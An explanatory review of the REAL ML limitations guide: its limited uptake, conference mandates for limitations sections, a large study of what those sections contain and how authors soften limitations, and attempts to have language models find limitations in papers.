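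Smith and colleagues call for a larger evaluation. A convincing one could randomly assign research teams either to use REAL ML or to spend the same amount of time on their limitations without it. Experts who didn't know which teams had used the guide would then read the finished papers and judge whether each team had found the problems that mattered most and explained how they affected its claims. Counting limitations would not be enough, since a team could add several trivial ones.

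## Has REAL ML been taken up, and has the reporting of limitations improved?

Other researchers have cited REAL ML, but there is almost no sign that they use it. No published paper, course or conference outside the authors' circle appears to have used its worksheet. Few papers in natural language processing, a large branch of machine learning, had limitations sections until the main conferences began to require them. As a result, every paper at a leading conference came to include one.

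### Where REAL ML has turned up

Smith and colleagues put the guide and worksheet on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents, under a license that lets anyone copy and adapt them with credit. The repository has had only five changes, so the team has apparently done little to develop the tool since publishing it. Some researchers may use the worksheet without anyone knowing, because downloading it leaves no public trace and authors rarely mention the notes they made before writing a paper.

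Microsoft Research promoted the guide in *Advancing human-centered AI*, a January 2023 roundup of its work on responsible AI. The post presents REAL ML largely as a way for researchers to reflect on whom they are creating AI for and how the limitations of their work could affect society once people use it. Smith and colleagues focus more on whether the findings are valid, and they treat broader impacts separately. A researcher who found the guide through the post might expect an ethics exercise and be surprised by its many questions about data and measurement.

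In June 2023, Smith summarized the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a nonprofit. Smith acknowledged that no tool can change the community's norms, but wrote that early evidence shows REAL ML to be useful. That claim is generous, because the only direct test was a survey of four people. We Count, a Canadian inclusive-design project, lists REAL ML among its online resources but links to Smith's summary rather than to the paper or the worksheet.

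As of May 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had counted about 26 works citing the paper. That is a modest number after four years, though Crossref misses citations when publishers don't send it their reference lists.

A citation doesn't show that anyone used the guide, either. Kou (2024), in *From Model Performance to Claim*, cites REAL ML only in a list of works on being open about limitations and impacts. But Kou's argument helps explain why researchers might not use such a guide. Researchers have proposed many ways to make machine learning more transparent, but few of their colleagues adopt them, and Kou thinks a major challenge is motivating scientists to do so.

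Kou's remedy is to hold researchers accountable for whether their claims hold up in later studies, and not only their scores. Suppose a team claims that its program detects misinformation with 95% accuracy and reduces human moderators' workload. A second team repeats the work and gets 85%, but finds that the moderators still save time. The accuracy claim fails, but the workload claim holds, at least in a weaker form. If researchers' reputations depended on this kind of test, they would have a selfish reason to state how far each claim extends. REAL ML gives them a method for stating those limits but doesn't provide that incentive.

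REAL ML's definition of a limitation has been taken up more than its worksheet. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) quote the definition word for word in *Rigor in AI*, citing REAL ML. They argue that rigorous AI research takes more than applying methods correctly, and they distinguish six kinds of rigor. They discuss limitations under *interpretative rigor*, which concerns whether researchers' claims follow from their findings.

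In one of their examples, the developers of a system that scores high on a test of mathematical reasoning could claim that it accurately solves linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The second claim needs far more support, including evidence that the test measures reasoning at all. Olteanu and colleagues add that researchers who fail to recognize a limitation may make claims they can't support, while those who recognize it but don't disclose it may lead others to misread or misuse the claims. Like Smith and colleagues, they distinguish limitations from impacts.

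REAL ML did influence *Rigor in AI*, but the two papers aren't independent. Solon Barocas co-wrote both, and three more of the ten people who wrote *Rigor in AI*, including its lead author, work at Microsoft Research.

### Conferences make the section compulsory

EMNLP required a limitations section in every accepted paper from 2022, and ACL followed in 2023. ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for the main ACL conferences, adopted the rule in December 2023, according to Thaeprasit and colleagues. The requirement therefore now covers all of those conferences.

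EMNLP's rule took effect within months of REAL ML's publication, but the timing is not evidence that one led to the other. NeurIPS had already started asking authors about limitations in 2021, and it still uses its checklist, which is less strict than EMNLP's rule.

The mandates had a large and immediate effect. The share of ACL and EMNLP papers with a separate limitations section rose from under 10% before the mandates to 97.8% at EMNLP 2022, 98.9% at ACL 2023 and 100% at EMNLP 2025. Thaeprasit and colleagues' software found no such section in 136 papers from after the mandates began. They checked these papers by hand and found that the software had made a mistake in 41 cases, another 50 papers discussed limitations under a different heading, and 45 did not discuss them.

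Disclosure of limitations probably rose by less than these figures, because the study counts only separate limitations sections, and some earlier authors will have mentioned limitations in their discussion or conclusion.

### What authors write when they have to

Thaeprasit and colleagues, at Chulalongkorn University in Thailand and Google Research, studied the contents of 16,067 limitations sections from ACL and EMNLP papers published between 2020 and 2025. There were too many to read closely, so they had one language model split each section into short passages and another label the passages, using a list of categories with definitions and examples. The second model could propose a new category when nothing on the list fit. The researchers reviewed the proposals and updated the list before moving on to the next batch of papers.

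They built their starting list of 18 kinds of limitation from a pilot run and from the taxonomy in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research*, not from REAL ML. The list later grew to 40. Their references include *Rigor in AI* but not the paper by Smith and colleagues.

To check the model's labels, the researchers coded 150 papers themselves. Their agreement with one another was 0.644, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. With the model counted as another coder, agreement was 0.647. The model's labels differed from the researchers' about as much as the researchers' labels differed from one another, which was a fair amount.

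The table gives the typical length of a limitations section and the average number of kinds of limitation it covers. EMNLP has required the section since 2022, and ACL since 2023.

| Year | ACL: median words | ACL: kinds of limitation | EMNLP: median words | EMNLP: kinds of limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 142 | 1.63 | 152.5 | 1.90 |
| 2021 | 191 | 2.44 | 150.5 | 1.70 |
| 2022 | 171.5 | 2.47 | 138 | 2.49 |
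| 2023 | 138 | 2.89 | 146 | 2.89 |
| 2024 | 139 | 2.91 | 150 | 2.93 |
| 2025 | 139 | 2.89 | 139 | 3.02 |

Authors now fit more kinds of limitation into about 140 to 150 words. At EMNLP in 2025, this left an average of at most about 46 words for each kind. The illustrative paragraph about crowd workers and toxic comments took 77 words to explain where a single limitation came from, how it affected the score and what a user should do about it, which would be hard to do in 46.

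The increase in variety may be partly an artifact. Fewer than 100 of the sections date from each of 2020 and 2021, so the averages for those years are unreliable. The list of categories also grew by 22 after the model had labeled the papers from 2020 to 2022, so it had more kinds to find in later papers. The biggest increase after the mandates began, from about 2.5 kinds to 2.9, came when the list grew, and the number has barely changed since 2023.

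The most common kind of limitation is what Thaeprasit and colleagues call a *scope limitation*, in which the authors say they tested only certain models, languages, tasks or datasets. It appeared in about 30% of the sections from 2020 and more than 65% of those from 2025. Remarks about model size or family grew fastest, from 1 section in 2020 to 1,097 in 2025. Authors usually made them because they couldn't afford to test larger models. Papers written entirely at large companies mentioned scope less often (57%) than papers with no large-company authors (64%), perhaps because the companies can pay for wider tests.

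As scope limitations became more common, *methodological constraints*, meaning weaknesses in the method itself, became less common. Scope limitations overtook them almost exactly when EMNLP's mandate began. Authors required to discuss limitations may have chosen scope as the safer subject, but Thaeprasit and colleagues warn that the spread of large language models in the same period could also explain the change. The result also calls for caution because their human coders agreed poorly on what counted as a methodological constraint, with an agreement score of only 0.341.

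Papers rarely mention some of the drawbacks on Smith and colleagues' list of seven types. Among full-length papers at ACL from 2021 to 2025, 21% mentioned heavy resource requirements, but only 1.6% mentioned possible misuse and 1.2% mentioned a problem with reproducibility. The low figure for misuse is less worrying because many authors in this field discuss misuse in a separate ethics section, but there is no such obvious place to discuss reproducibility.

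Limitations sections also look much alike across the field. Thaeprasit and colleagues compared 29 research areas on 40 kinds of limitation, and only 32 of the 1,160 combinations differed clearly from the average. Understandably, papers on human-centered language processing mentioned societal and ethical risks almost six times as often as expected, and papers on summarization mentioned their reliance on automatic scoring about three times as often. The similarity could mean that authors copy one another's stock phrases, which Ross and Bibler Zaidi advise against. But many kinds of limitation are rare, which makes real differences between areas hard to detect.

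### Softened limitations

Thaeprasit and colleagues also looked at what authors write just before and after a limitation. To find which sequences were more common than expected by chance, they shuffled the order of the passages within each section 2,000 times and compared the results with the real order.

They call one pattern the *soft landing*, in which the author states a limitation and then moves to future work or explains why the problem was unavoidable. The team with the pneumonia program might write, "We used X-rays from one hospital. We plan to add more hospitals in future work." When the text after a limitation wasn't another limitation, it was future work 40.2% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the shuffled sections. It was a justification 19.7% of the time, compared with 17.0%.

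In the *preemptive buffer*, a strong result comes before the limitation, as in "Our program outperforms every earlier system, although it misses many cases in children." A strong result came immediately before 23.3% of the admissions that a method had performed poorly, compared with 9.1% in the shuffled sections.

Both patterns resemble the dismissive style that Lingard criticizes, but neither is necessarily evasive. A note on future work can help other researchers see which gap to fill, which is one of the reasons Smith and colleagues give for disclosing limitations. An author who reports that a program does well overall but badly on children's X-rays may simply be describing the results accurately. Readers can't infer an author's intent from the order of the passages, and the excess of future work is fairly small, at about seven percentage points.

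When authors admitted that test examples might have leaked into the training data, they immediately described a countermeasure 24% of the time, twice the rate in the shuffled sections.

A worse problem is that some limitations sections state no limitation. Thaeprasit and colleagues found 90 of these among the papers from 2025, or 1.4%. Some gave the limitation only as a plan, such as "Testing at more hospitals remains a subject for future work." The reader has to work out that the team tested at only one. Such a section still satisfies the conference's rule, so the 100% for EMNLP 2025 is the share of papers with the right heading, not quite the share that disclose a limitation.

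For *LimGen* (2024), Faizullah, Urlana and Mishra read 60 papers closely and already noted that many authors presented their future plans as limitations. They also found that in more than half of the papers, the stated limitation was not easy to work out from the rest of the text. That is a good argument for requiring a limitations section, because it suggests that authors often disclose things a careful reader would have missed.

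### Can language models find the limitations instead?

Several groups have tried to automate the search for limitations. For *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research*, researchers created 1,000 test cases by planting flaws in 500 papers on language processing, for example by removing an important comparison or swapping in an unsuitable dataset. They asked language models for the three most significant limitations in the relevant part of each paper. GPT-4o named the right kind of flaw in 52% of cases, compared with 86% for human experts. Letting GPT-4o consult related papers raised its score to 64%.

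GPT-4o dates from 2024 and today's models are far more capable, so its score is a poor guide to what an author could get now. Planted flaws are also an imperfect test. In *Tampered ML* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same general kind, the researchers caution that language models helped create and judge the test cases and may misjudge how severe a flaw is. They also point out that their source papers, which were among the most highly rated at major conferences, tend to be clearly written, which could make a planted flaw easier to spot. Here they tell readers which way a problem may skew the results, as Puhan and colleagues recommend.

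Other groups work from limitations that people have written. For *BAGELS* (2025), Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues assembled a dataset of limitations stated by authors, partly to help editors deal with papers that report too little. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026), Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori divided the work among several copies of a language model. One collected the limitations that the authors had admitted, another looked for flaws in the method, a third acted as a reviewer and a fourth searched related papers. With GPT-4o mini, a small model, the best version covered 15.5% more of the known limitations than a single request to the model did, again as scored by a language model.

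Al Azher and colleagues compiled their list of known limitations from what authors and reviewers had written about the same 2,700 NeurIPS papers from 2022 and 2023. On average, authors stated six or seven limitations per paper, and reviewers added another 10 to 12. These numbers can't be compared with the three kinds per paper in the ACL and EMNLP study, which counted categories rather than individual statements. The gap doesn't prove that authors were hiding things, since reviewers may raise points that aren't limitations or that the authors sincerely dispute. But it does mean that an author who leaves out a limitation has little reason to expect that nobody will notice.

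Like a reviewer, a program that reads only the finished paper has no access to what the authors left out. If the pneumonia team discarded blurred X-rays and never mentioned it, a language model might raise the question of whether the images were typical, but only the team knows that they weren't. A failed experiment or a decision made to save money can go unreported in the same way. REAL ML starts with these events, so it is more a complement to a language model than a rival. The model can suggest weaknesses that the authors have stopped noticing, and the authors can add what happened during the project and judge how much each problem matters to their claims.

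### Does candor cost authors acceptance?

This evidence doesn't settle whether the researchers Smith and colleagues interviewed were right to fear that disclosing limitations leads to rejection. Al Azher and colleagues name that fear as an important cause of superficial limitations sections, but they cite earlier authors for this claim and didn't test it. Thaeprasit and colleagues studied only accepted papers, so their data can't show whether reviewers rejected papers that disclosed their limitations more openly. A direct test would compare reviewers' scores for two versions of the same paper, only one of which openly states a serious limitation.

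The mandates have made it less risky to include a limitations section, because reviewers can't hold one against a paper when every paper must have one. Authors still choose what to put in it, and admitting that a study covered only small models or only English is safer than admitting that the method has a basic weakness. Scope limitations may have become more common because authors are choosing the least damaging thing to admit, or because models have become too expensive to test fully and authors are being honest about it.
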